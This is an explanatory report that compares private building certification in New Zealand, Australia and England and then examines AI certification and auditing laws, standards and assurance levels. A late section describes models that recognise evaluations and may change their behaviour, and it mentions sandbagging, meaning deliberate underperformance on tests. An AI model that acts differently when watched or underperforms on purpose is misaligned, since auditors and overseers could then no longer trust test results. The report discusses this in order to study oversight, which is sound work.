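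She also rejected the description of the council as a guarantor, because the trustees wanted it to pay for its own failure to check, not for the certifier's bad inspections. She objected to ending the case before trial, when nobody had established which reports the council had received or whether its staff had ever looked at the plans.

The majority replied that the system already had a way to catch such cases. Certifiers and owners both had to notify the council if a certifier could no longer inspect a job, and the council then had to take over. After the restrictions of December 2002, the regulator's officials had gone through Approved Building Certifiers' files with the firm's staff to find jobs it could no longer certify. This review and similar ones of other certifiers sent about 1,100 files to the council. The majority reasoned that if the officials had reviewed the firm's files accurately,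 it would have kept only jobs within its authority. The 1990 report never worked out what a duty to check would involve, and it was probably not written with such technical restrictions in mind.

This answer does not cover files that the review missed, and on the facts that the judges assumed, the McNamaras' file was one of them. Otherwise the system relied on reports from the certifier, which would lose the job by reporting itself, and from the developer, who wanted a certificate to sell the house. The Court of Appeal's remark that the owner had turned its back on the council also fits the developer better than the trustees. The developer chose the certifier and saved the $6,458 in fees, while the trustees had no part in that choice and ended up with a leaking house.

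The majority had reason to worry, though, that a broad duty to check would have made councils supervise their competitors for a fraction of the normal fee and be liable if they missed something. Elias's narrower duty, to compare each certificate with the public register and look at the plans when a restriction applied, would have cost much less. She thought councils could have charged for it, which William Young doubted. Nobody tested the cost of such a check, because the case never reached trial.

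Tipping and McGrath were in the majority in both 2012 cases, siding with the council in May and with the owners in October. Their votes were consistent because the council itself had inspected the hotel but not the McNamaras' house.

### Owners with and without a solvent defendant

Whether the buyer of a leaking house could recover anything therefore depended heavily on whom the developer had hired to inspect it. The October judgment stated expressly that private certifiers owed the same duty as councils, so a buyer could sue either for a careless inspection. But councils were solvent, and winning against a certifier in liquidation might bring in nothing. William Young noted in a footnote that finding a solvent defendant had been no problem with councils but "rather awkward" with certifiers.

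Insurance was supposed to remove the difference. In the McNamaras' case, the Court of Appeal had reasoned that an approved insurer would cover a careless certifier's liability. But Approved Building Certifiers' insurer had withdrawn much of that cover more than a year before the firm certified the house. When courts relied on such insurance in interpreting the 1991 Act, the market for it had already largely shut down.

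This group of owners was probably large, since private certifiers had handled about half of Auckland's building work. Some of them could still claim part of their loss from the council. If the council had taken over a half-finished job, it would be liable for its own inspections from then on.

Perversely, this division left an owner whose council had inspected badly better off financially than one whose certifier had inspected equally badly. A developer who hired a certifier for leniency could also take away the buyers' best chance of compensation.

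### What the public paid

Court judgments give only a partial idea of what councils spent, because most claims over multi-unit buildings settled before trial, according to *Sunset Terraces emerges from the gloom*. In 2008, Sunset Terraces was one of only two such cases to have reached a High Court judgment. PwC's figure of $11.3 billion doesn't separate out what councils paid, because it covers all repair costs, including those of owners who never recovered anything. The $19 million at stake in Spencer on Byron shows how large a single claim could be. The council could have charged $6,588 for inspecting the McNamaras' house, and a council would need nearly 2,900 such fees to bring in $19 million, before paying any inspectors.

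In 2011 the government offered homeowners an alternative to going to court. It would pay 25% of the agreed repair cost, and a participating council would pay another 25%, if the owner gave up the right to sue either of them. The owner would have to cover the other half.

Under the package, an owner whose council had clearly been careless accepted half of the repair cost when a court might have awarded all of it, but avoided years of litigation and the risk of failing to prove negligence. The package also capped the council's share, which joint and several liability could otherwise have raised to the full amount. The Crown's reasons must have been partly political, since no court had made the national supervising body pay for defective work.

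The exchange made less sense where a private certifier had signed off the house, because after the McNamaras' case the owner generally had no claim against the council to give up. The council therefore had no legal reason to contribute.

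## Private building certification in Australia and England

When Australian governments introduced private certifiers in the 1990s, they mostly settled by statute whether a council must pay for a private certifier's mistakes, a question New Zealand's Supreme Court had to decide in 2012. Australian building laws derive from a 1991 model act, which let an owner go to the council as before or hire a private certifier to approve everything from the plans to the certificate that lets people move in. If the owner hired a private certifier, the council only filed the documents. Shergold and Weir (2018), in *Building Confidence*, explain that the model limited the council's role for reasons of liability.

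### Private certifiers in the Australian states

Victoria began allowing private certifiers in 1994, and New South Wales and Queensland followed in 1998. Four of the eight states and territories, including the three with the most building work, adopted the model's division of roles. In the other four, the local or territory government could still accept a private certificate without forming its own opinion or taking on liability. By 2018, private certifiers were involved in the vast majority of building approvals in Australia, and most councils had lost much of their capacity to inspect.

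The owner appointed the certifier and paid its fee. On an apartment project the owner was the developer, who would sell the flats rather than keep them. On a private house the builder often influenced the owner's choice, and Victoria did not bar builders from appointing the certifier on a homeowner's behalf until 2016.

The model act also required certifiers, engineers and architects to carry insurance, and required judges to apply proportionate liability. The owner therefore bore a bankrupt builder's share of the loss, whereas in New Zealand a solvent council would have borne it. If a private certifier had done the inspecting, the owner usually had no council to sue.

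Councils still had powers to act against unlawful building, and their associations complained that councils had to deal with the results of poor private certification without the money to do it. Private certifiers complained that when they referred an uncooperative builder to the authorities, the authorities sometimes ignored the referral or started investigating the certifier.

### What Building Confidence found

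Australia's federal, state and territory building ministers commissioned the report in mid-2017, just after the Grenfell Tower fire in London. Peter Shergold had headed the prime minister's department, and Bronwyn Weir was a lawyer who advised governments and councils on building regulation. They held 55 meetings with ministers, regulators and industry bodies.

Shergold and Weir concluded that private certification always carries a conflict of interest, because certifiers earn their living from the designers, owners and builders whose work they judge. They accepted that council inspection also had poor practices, and that many private certifiers had high integrity and were under pressure from clients, regulators and insurers. Some of the people they consulted thought that 25 years of private certification had made many of the industry's problems worse, and Shergold and Weir wrote that they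 "tend to agree".

They gave equal weight to weak supervision. Most regulators said they had never audited private certifiers on their own initiative, or had started only in the previous three or four years, and the audits mostly checked paperwork. Licensing bodies had suspended or cancelled a private certifier's registration in only two of the eight states and territories. Five had no code of conduct for certifiers, which made it hard to discipline them for misconduct that was not an offence.

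Even a diligent certifier saw only part of the job. On large apartment projects, the builder usually took over the design as well as the construction, and kept changing the design after the certifier had approved the plans. Some of the most important safety features were hidden by the time anyone visited.

Three of the report's 24 recommendations dealt directly with certifiers. The first was to set legal limits on conflicts of interest. A certifier could not take a job if it had helped with the design, had a financial interest in the work, or was related to someone who had. A client could end the appointment only with a regulator's approval or through a set procedure, which would stop a developer from sacking a strict certifier halfway through. The certifier would also send inspection results straight to the owner. The second was a code of conduct with legal force that would put compliance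 and the public interest first. The third would let certifiers order a builder to fix or stop work, and would require them to report suspected fraud and major departures from approved plans.

Shergold and Weir did not recommend ending clients' choice of certifier, but left the decision to each government. They noted that some governments were considering a "cab-rank" system, in which officials assign the certifier, and that others might let a private firm handle only one stage of a project. Without such a change, a developer who found a certifier too strict could still hire a different one for the next project, as in New Zealand.

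The two reviewers based these findings mostly on what people told them and on earlier government reviews. They admitted that it was hard to tell how often certifiers avoided acting against their clients, and they gave no separate defect rates for private and council inspection. Australia had also moved to a performance-based code, as New Zealand had, so the effects of the code and private certification are again hard to separate.

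### Who paid for Australia's defective apartment blocks

In November 2014 a fire climbed 13 storeys of the Lacrosse building in Melbourne within minutes, and more than 400 people had to leave. The builder had finished the tower in 2012, using aluminium panels with a combustible polyethylene core, and a private certifier had approved it. In 2019 a Victorian tribunal ordered the builder to pay the owners about A$5.7 million and let it recover nearly all of that from the fire engineer, the certifier and the architect. The builder was able to pay, and the fire had already proved that the panels were dangerous.

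Owners of other blocks with the same kind of cladding faced a large bill without either advantage. In July 2019 Victoria announced a A$600 million fund to replace the most dangerous cladding on private apartment buildings. Half came from the state budget and half from a higher levy on building permits, so people commissioning new buildings helped pay to repair old ones. In return, the state took over the owners' right to sue those responsible. In 2011 New Zealand's government had also asked owners to give something up in return for help, but it and the councils offered only half the repair cost.

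New South Wales offered owners interest-free loans, so they still had to pay for the work itself. Queensland required owners to check their buildings for combustible cladding but did not set up a comparable fund. The share of the cost that owners paid for the same defect therefore depended on their state.

On Christmas Eve 2018, residents of Opal Tower, a new 36-storey building in Sydney with 392 apartments, heard loud cracking and had to leave. Engineers appointed by the state found design and construction faults that had left some of the concrete supports too weak. A certifier would have struggled to find the design fault, because certifiers normally accept a structural engineer's certificate without repeating the calculations. The builder, Icon, paid for repairs and temporary accommodation, then sued its insurers to recover the cost.

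Residents of Mascot Towers, a block of about 130 apartments, had to leave in June 2019 after cracks spread through its supporting beams. The building was about ten years old, and the period for claiming under the statutory building warranties had ended. The state helped with rent, but the owners still had to pay mortgages and levies on homes they could not live in, and they bore most of the loss.

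In 2021 the New South Wales building commissioner and the association of apartment-building managers surveyed managers about recently built blocks of four storeys or more. The managers reported serious defects in the shared parts of 39% of the buildings, most often failed waterproofing. In a second survey in 2023, the figure was 53%. Some of the rise may reflect closer checking, and managers with defects to report may have been more likely to respond. Neither survey compared blocks passed by private certifiers with blocks passed by councils, of which there were few by then.

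### How the Australian rules changed

Insurers reacted to cladding much as they had to New Zealand's leaking houses. *What's Being Done About the Building Sector's 'Crisis of Confidence'* (Aliento, 2019) reported that insurers were restricting cover for builders and certifiers, and that the building ministers took up the problem in July 2019. Unlike New Zealand's supervising body, several Australian states changed their rules so that certifiers could keep working with policies that excluded cladding. Certifying firms stayed open, but owners with cladding claims could no longer count on the certifier's insurance.

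The NSW Government (2019), responding to *Building Confidence*, promised the biggest overhaul of building laws in the state's history. A new licensing law for certifiers took effect in July 2020. A second law, which took effect that September, let the regulator inspect apartment blocks during construction and stop the certifier from issuing the certificate that lets people move in. The power to block the certificate partly addresses the conflict of interest, because a friendly certifier can no longer guarantee that a developer will get one.

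In August 2026 the state's parliament passed a further bill. *NSW Passes New Building Approvals Law* (Hynes, 2026) reported that it raised penalties for certifiers to A$1.1 million and was still awaiting assent in late September. *NSW passes building reform bill to fast-track housing approvals* (Martin, 2026) described the bill mainly as a way to simplify and speed up approvals and encourage factory-built housing.

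Other governments moved more slowly. In *Building surveyor Code of Conduct*, Victoria's regulator, the VBA, described the code as a key part of its work for 2020, but it had only begun to consult on it. Officials from across the country also agreed on model rules for certifiers' independence and enforcement powers. *Building surveyor integrity and their role in enforcement*, which contains the rules, reports that state and territory governments had agreed only to consider implementing them. Regulators can use codes and penalties to punish a certifier whose leniency is discovered, but the client can still choose the certifier.

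### Approved inspectors in England

England opened building inspection to private firms seven years before New Zealand did. Under the Building Act 1984, a client could appoint an *approved inspector*, a private certifier, in place of the council. The inspector sent the council an *initial notice*, took over checking plans and site work, and issued a final certificate. The council kept the power to enforce the rules. If the inspector could not finish, the job went back to the council in what English officials call a *reversion*.

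Competition developed slowly, according to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up to review the system. The National House Building Council (NHBC), which also sells warranties on new homes, became the first approved inspector in 1986 and was the only one for about a decade. Other firms joined after a register opened in 1997. In 2012 and 2013 the government removed several points at which builders had to notify the council, and inspectors gained more discretion over how often to visit. About 80 private firms now operate alongside nearly 250 council departments.

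Selling both inspections and warranties gave NHBC a reason to inspect carefully, since it would have to pay under the warranty for some of the defects it missed. The panel saw merit in this arrangement, but it also heard objections that warranty income lets a provider sell inspection cheaply and that using one visit for both purposes removes a second check. It asked the government to look into these concerns but saw no reason in principle to forbid the combination.

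### What the Grenfell inquiry found

The fire at Grenfell Tower on 14 June 2017 killed 72 people. It spread up the outside of the building through cladding added in a recent refurbishment. The inspector who approved the refurbishment worked for the local council, not for a private firm.

The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found that the council's inspector had not properly examined the design or the choice of materials, and that the building control department bore considerable responsibility for the tower's dangerous condition. The same council owned the building. The panel later observed that a council that both runs and inspects large building projects has a conflict of interest even when no private firm is involved.

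The Inquiry attributed part of the problem to "the introduction of commercial interests into the system". Approved inspectors had an incentive to win and keep clients, and competing with them gave councils the same incentive. Many developers, contractors and architects had come to treat building control as a source of advice. On this account, opening inspection to private firms also made public inspectors more lenient, so comparing the two groups' defect rates would understate the harm.

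A shortage of staff is a competing explanation. Inside Housing's *Austerity measures left council inspector who approved Grenfell reviewing 130 projects* reported the inspector's evidence that he was handling 130 projects at once. In September 2013 the council had reorganised the department to make it "self-funding" and had cut many of its staff. The two explanations overlap, because a department that depends on fees is more exposed to competition, but an inspector with 130 projects might well have missed the cladding even in a system with no private firms.

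The Inquiry was just as critical of the bodies that certified the products. The British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier, had certified the type of panel used on the tower. The manufacturer, Arconic, had concealed test results showing how badly the panel burned when folded into the shape used at Grenfell. The Inquiry found that Arconic's dishonesty succeeded largely because the certifier was incompetent and too willing to accommodate its customers. It found similar faults in the certificates for two brands of combustible insulation issued by Local Authority Building Control, which represents council inspectors.

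The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of product certifiers, should also have noticed the problem. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry, which covers the service in a chapter of its volume on testing and marketing, concluded that its assessments lacked rigour and relied too much on the certifiers' candour. The council's inspector, the product certifier and the accreditation body had each depended on information from the party they were supposed to check.

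The Inquiry recommended that a new construction regulator certify products itself. The UK government refused, arguing in its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) that this would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator. It has proposed to keep private product certifiers but require them to hold a licence from the national regulator and follow a statutory code. The licence would give the regulator direct power over firms that previously answered mainly to the accreditation service. By September 2026 the government had consulted on its product reforms but had not published its response.

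### Who paid for England's cladding

English flat-owners received the first bills, since they usually hold long leases that oblige them to contribute to repairs. The general rule against recovering pure economic loss gave them little chance of suing the inspector successfully. From 2018 the government opened a series of funds for tall buildings, and in 2022 Parliament protected most flat-owners from paying for cladding repairs. Large developers later signed contracts to repair the blocks they had built. In 2024 the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported an official central estimate of £16.6 billion for the whole programme, of which the government intended taxpayers to pay no more than £5.1 billion.

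The newest source of money is a levy on development. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reported that it had come into force by 1 October 2026 and that officials were then monitoring 4,697 blocks for possible repair. As in Victoria, buyers and builders of new homes will pay for defects in other people's homes. Inspectors and product certifiers have contributed little of the money. Repairs are still slow nine years after the fire. Apps (2026), in *Will the government's new remediation bill actually work?*, described a parliamentary committee questioning witnesses in November 2026 about a bill to speed them up.

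### Whether commercial firms should inspect buildings

The Building Safety Act 2022 ended clients' choice of inspector for higher-risk buildings, mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. A new Building Safety Regulator oversees that work and must approve it at set stages before it can proceed. Individual inspectors in both the public and private sectors must register, and approved inspectors have become registered building control approvers. Clients can still choose their inspector for other buildings, which make up most of the work.

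The Inquiry had asked for an independent panel to consider whether people with a commercial interest should perform building control at all. Judith Hackitt, an engineer who had reviewed building regulations after the fire, led the panel. It reported in May 2026 that nobody designing a system from scratch would let those being regulated choose their regulator. It argued that competition drives fees below the cost of proper inspection, so firms inspect too little. It heard of standard houses that nobody inspected until they were complete, when structural defects were already hidden.

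The enforcement rules made the pressure worse, because only a council can formally order work to stop. A private firm that wants to act against a builder has to hand the job back and lose the client. The panel heard that some firms put this off, and that councils then received difficult projects late and without warning. Councils also had to take on projects from firms that went out of business, including about 250 left by Corporate Approved Inspectors soon after the panel reported. The panel recommended giving private firms the power to issue compliance and stop notices, much as Shergold and Weir had recommended in Australia.

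The panel's long-term plan would keep private firms but stop clients from choosing their inspector. A small number of public bodies, independent of the councils, would assign each project to an inspector according to competence, capacity and risk, and would issue the completion certificate themselves. During the transition, clients could state a preference. The panel preferred that these bodies not carry out inspections, so they would have no reason to assign work to themselves. Private firms could then get inspection work without having to please clients, but they would have to satisfy the body that assigned it.

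The main practical obstacle is a shortage of inspectors. The panel cited figures suggesting that England is about 2,000 short and that another 1,500 will retire by 2035. It therefore warned against changing the system faster than the workforce could absorb while the government is also trying to deliver 1.5 million new homes. Like Shergold and Weir, the panel relied mainly on what practitioners told it and did not compare defects between sectors. It acknowledged that many failures begin in design and construction, before any inspector is involved.

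The UK government has not yet decided whether to end the client's choice. It accepted the panel's diagnosis in its initial response, *Building Control Independent Panel report* (2026), and promised further analysis and consultation. In its September progress report, it marked the Inquiry's two recommendations on the subject as complete because they had called only for a panel to consider the question. On 20 October 2026, a minister said in UK Parliament's *Sewers* (2026) that a full response would come in due course. The minister added that whoever carries out the work remains responsible for meeting the building regulations, even after an inspector has issued a final certificate.

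### The three countries compared

| | Who chose the certifier | What backed it | Who paid in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, 1991 Act | The owner, often a developer | Compulsory insurance, which insurers cut back from 2002 | Owners; ratepayers, mostly where a council had inspected |
| Australia (Victoria, New South Wales, Queensland) | The owner or developer, often with the builder's influence | Compulsory insurance, later with cladding exclusions | Owners; some builders, professionals and insurers; taxpayers and permit-holders in Victoria |
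| England | The client; since the 2022 Act, no choice for higher-risk buildings | Compulsory insurance; the council took over unfinished inspections | Flat-owners at first, then taxpayers, developers and a levy on new building |

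## AI certification schemes and what their certificates vouch for

New Zealand, Australia and England let private firms inspect buildings only after public inspectors had done the job for decades, under rules that everyone in the trade knew. AI certification is starting without a similar period of public inspection or such well-known rules. By late 2026, California and Illinois had passed laws on AI auditors, the European Union had postponed its compulsory checks, and private firms were selling voluntary certificates. The schemes differ so much that "certified AI" has no fixed meaning.

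| Scheme | Who certifies | Is it compulsory? | What the certifier examines | Who supervises the certifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors, some of which the state may designate as IVOs | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | Mainly the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law | Government Operations Agency |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Any competent firm with no financial tie to the developer | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | Nobody the Act names |
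| EU AI Act | Notified bodies | For some high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Quality management and technical documentation | The member state that designated the body |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Private certification firms | No | How a company manages its AI work | Usually a national accreditation body |

### California's two laws

California's governor signed both laws on 9 September 2026. The final text of SB 813, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), has an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, choose the certifiers. Legislators amended the bill heavily, and many summaries still describe a version that gave this job to a new state commission. By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish how an auditor can apply to become an IVO and what criteria it has to meet. It must also decide when it would suspend or end a designation. The law sets no date for designating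 the first IVO.

An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must look at existing standards and convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But the law does not require the agency to choose one standard for all IVOs, so two of them could measure the same model differently.

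SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO, and it does not describe a certificate. Each year an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods and any changes in its governance or funding, but it does not have to report its audit findings. The agency must state prominently on its website that publishing the criteria does not mean the state endorses any AI system. The meaning of an IVO's approval will therefore depend largely on what the IVO chooses to write, although a court may consider some audits.

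Under AB 1405, the agency must open a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that day only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. A registered auditor must avoid ties that would impair its independence and give each client a report with a signed and dated statement that it followed the law's procedure. The statement need not address whether the AI is safe. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them.

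California has thus regulated auditors without requiring anyone to use them. A developer that wants no audit can decline to commission one.

### The compulsory audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires large AI developers to undergo third-party audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signature a day later and describes the law as the first in the US with such a requirement. Similar laws in California and New York only require developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

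The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires *large frontier developers* to hire an independent auditor every year. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first meets this definition if that is later. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety, but it needs no licence or state approval. Latham & Watkins expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

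The developer writes much of the standard that the auditor checks it against. The Act requires each company to publish a *frontier AI framework*, a document explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, and lists ten subjects the framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous and how it protects the model's *weights*, the numbers produced by training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The company sets its own thresholds and must then follow them. In building terms, the builder writes much of the code and the inspector checks that the builder kept to it. The Act penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company that faithfully follows a lax framework could still pass.

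The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It may see everything reasonably necessary for this, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may keep its permitted redactions, so they might never read the most important passages. A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation.

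### Other American proposals

Other states are moving more cautiously. Connecticut's HB 5222 provides for a pilot scheme. Virginia's HB 797 required a legislative commission to recommend how the state should license AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for such laws, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

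No federal law requires an audit. Latham & Watkins describe a June 2026 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Members of Congress have introduced bills that would go further, but none had become law by early December. Illinois would let a developer follow a federal regime instead of the state's if the state agency decides that the federal one includes equivalent independent audits, a condition that a voluntary review would not meet.

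### Notified bodies and voluntary certificates

The EU's AI Act requires outside certification for only some high-risk AI systems. Developers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assess their own compliance. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need an outside certifier, called a notified body, unless they have applied the official European standards. For AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, the notified body that checks the product also checks the AI. General-purpose models, including those behind chatbots, do not go to notified bodies, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises their developers.

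A notified body examines the developer's quality management and technical documentation, and it must test the system itself if it finds the developer's tests inadequate. Its certificate can last up to four years for stand-alone systems and five for AI built into regulated products. The EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026, largely because the European standards were not ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

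ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known voluntary standard. It covers an organisation's *AI management system*, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits it uses to manage its AI work. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, obtained one in January 2025. The certificate applies to the company rather than its models, so a well-managed developer can hold one even if its newest model does something dangerous that nobody anticipated.

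### Four things a certificate can state

The designer of a certification scheme has to decide what the certifier will attest to before deciding who should certify or who should pay for mistakes. The four main possibilities each require different work.

A certifier can confirm that the developer has published its framework, filed its reports and named the people responsible. These paperwork checks are quick and leave little room for dispute. Shergold and Weir found that most of the audits Australian regulators carried out on building certifiers were of this kind. Such audits would expose a firm that ignored the rules, but would not show whether a wall was sound.

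A certifier has to see controls operate before stating that they work. Suppose a framework requires a named executive to review tests of whether each model can help with biological weapons before the model goes on sale. The certifier would pick several past releases, find the reviews, compare their dates with the launch dates and ask whether the executive had ever delayed a release. Illinois requires part of this in its detailed assessment of internal controls, which covers whether senior staff have the power to do their jobs. California's covered audits also concern controls. However, a control can work as designed and still be too weak if the executive applies a threshold that lets dangerous models through.

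A statement that the model behaved well in tests is about the product itself. It is only as informative as the tests, so the certifier has to name them and disclose what access it had. Illinois doesn't require its auditors to test any model. They can comply by checking whether the developer did the testing it promised.

The public mostly wants to know whether a system is safe to deploy, but none of the laws or standards described here requires a certifier to say so. To say so, a certifier would need evidence of all the other kinds, plus a judgement about who will use the system, for what, and how much risk is acceptable. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a system's *outputs*, such as test scores and refusal rates, from its *outcomes*, the effects on people once it is in use. It argues that certificates should rest on independently checked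 outcomes, because a firm can follow a responsible process and still produce a harmful system. However, outcomes appear only after release, so they can support the renewal of a certificate but not the decision to release a new model.

A building's final certificate falls between these categories. It states that the work meets a code that describes results, so a buyer who reads it as a promise of a dry house is nearly right, although the inspector does not guarantee one. The Illinois audit is further from what people will take it to mean. A developer that passes could truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had found it compliant with a state AI safety law, and many customers would conclude that somebody had found its models safe.

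### How sure the certifier is

Two certifiers can issue the same statement after doing very different amounts of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* to show how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels grade the strength of a conclusion, not its subject, so they don't match the four statements one-to-one. The designer of a certification scheme has to specify both a statement and a level.

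At level 1 the auditor spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on one AI system. The auditor queries the system from outside, reads a limited set of internal documents and takes the developer's word for most of the rest. Such an audit can find dangerous abilities that show up under standard tests, or a glaring gap between a policy and its documentation. It would miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a model the company had not disclosed. The paper's example of a level 1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

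A level 2 audit takes months and covers the company as well as the system. The auditor interviews staff, reads records of release decisions, inspects samples of training logs and repeats some of the developer's tests to check the results. The auditor can therefore discover sloppy practice or selective reporting of favourable results, but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

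Only levels 3 and 4 deal with deliberate deception. Level 3 would involve years of oversight, with full access to the models' internals and authority to examine anything. At level 4, several independent teams would make unannounced inspections and check the computing hardware for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered neither level feasible yet, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

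A level 1 audit can support a statement about paperwork. A statement that controls work needs at least a level 2 audit, because an auditor who relies on what managers say cannot know whether staff follow the rules. To state credibly that a frontier system is safe, an auditor who allows for the possibility that the developer is lying would need methods that did not exist when the paper appeared. That possibility is real, since the manufacturer of Grenfell's cladding panels deceived their certifier.

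The Illinois Act sets no assurance level. The access it grants could support level 2, since the auditor may see whatever is reasonably necessary. But an auditor who cannot copy documents or take notes will struggle to show afterwards how it reached its conclusion. Much will depend on the auditor's contract with the developer.

### No settled code

New Zealand's building inspectors had a code that set the required result and approved documents that offered a way to achieve it. AI certifiers have little of either. Researchers have produced many tests and guidelines. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, sees value in outside assessment, but its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that it is still notoriously hard to build a test that reliably measures what its designers intend, and that there is little agreement on the main risks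 or how they might arise. The Transparency Coalition, which strongly supports audits, acknowledges that the only generally recognised American framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that a federal standards institute published in 2023.

Legislators have dealt with the gap by referring to standards that others have yet to write. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which give more guidance on how to conduct an audit than on how dangerous a model may be. California told an agency to find out what standards exist. The EU waited for its standards and postponed its dates when they were late. Each approach leaves certifiers to decide much of what to require, at least at first, and a certifier can more easily be lenient where no rule defines a pass.

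Without a code, it is also harder to show that a certifier was careless. The adjudicators in the Putmans' case could compare the cladding with the manufacturer's instructions and ask why the inspector had missed the difference. An AI auditor accused of carelessness could answer that competent people disagree about which tests to run. Because of that disagreement, even a careful auditor cannot be sure which tests a court will later think it should have run.

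### Models change after the audit

Developers revise models after release, change the software around them and adjust the filters that block harmful requests. People also find new uses for the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion that was accurate at the time can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. A level 1 audit can take longer than that, and Illinois requires only one audit a year.

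A certificate can also become outdated because the company changes. Papakonstantinou and colleagues note that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team, Microsoft eliminated its ethics and society division, and OpenAI reorganised its safety work several times. An earlier certificate for any of those teams' controls would have described an arrangement that no longer existed. Papakonstantinou and colleagues contrast AI with aviation and medicine, where regulators keep collecting failure reports long after approving a product.

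Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters, such as governance, in periodic deep reviews and again after a major release or a serious incident. Automated checks would monitor the parts that change daily. Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse automatically once a key assumption stopped being true. At level 2, auditors would also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

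Someone has to decide which changes invalidate a certificate. If every small revision did, a developer that updates often would rarely hold one. The EU requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but exempts changes to a system that keeps learning if the developer set them out in advance and documented them for the original assessment. Illinois leaves more to the developer, whose own framework must explain when it considers a model modified enough to need new disclosures. The developer, which has the most to gain from avoiding a review, therefore has some control over when one happens.

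### Models that recognise a test

A safety test is informative if the model behaves in use as it did in the test. That may not hold if the model recognises that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour as a result. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before release, calls this *evaluation awareness*. The press release for an international scientific report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), stated in February that some models could tell tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

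In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings of December 2026. This is one model in one test, and the figure does not show that the model behaved differently as a result. But an auditor who saw only good behaviour in such a test could not tell, from that result alone, whether the model would behave as well if it believed nobody was checking. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended.

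This weakens statements about tests, and therefore any statement that a system is safe, much more than statements about paperwork or company controls. Certifiers have partial remedies. AISI has built a tool that makes test settings look more like real use, and Level 2 auditors would look inside the model for signs of *sandbagging*, deliberate underperformance on a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main means of control. It favours relying more on releasing models in stages, monitoring them in use, handling incidents and renewing permission repeatedly. Under that approach, a certificate issued at launch would be one of several checks and would matter less than a building's final certificate does.

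### Buildings hide their defects too

One could object that building inspection has faced the same problems. In New Zealand, cladding hid missing flashings. Australian builders changed designs after certifiers had approved them, and Grenfell's cladding was a later addition. Builders also know when an inspector is coming and can prepare. Governments certified buildings anyway, and few people think they should have responded to leaking houses by ending inspections.

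The objection is largely right about hidden defects, and in one respect AI is easier to inspect. An auditor can keep an exact copy of the model, repeat a test thousands of times and, with the developer's cooperation, test the model with its safety filters switched off. Nobody could have rebuilt the Putmans' stairwell to find out when the water got in. A building inspector has to arrive before the cladding goes on, but an AI auditor can return to an old version months later if the developer has kept it.

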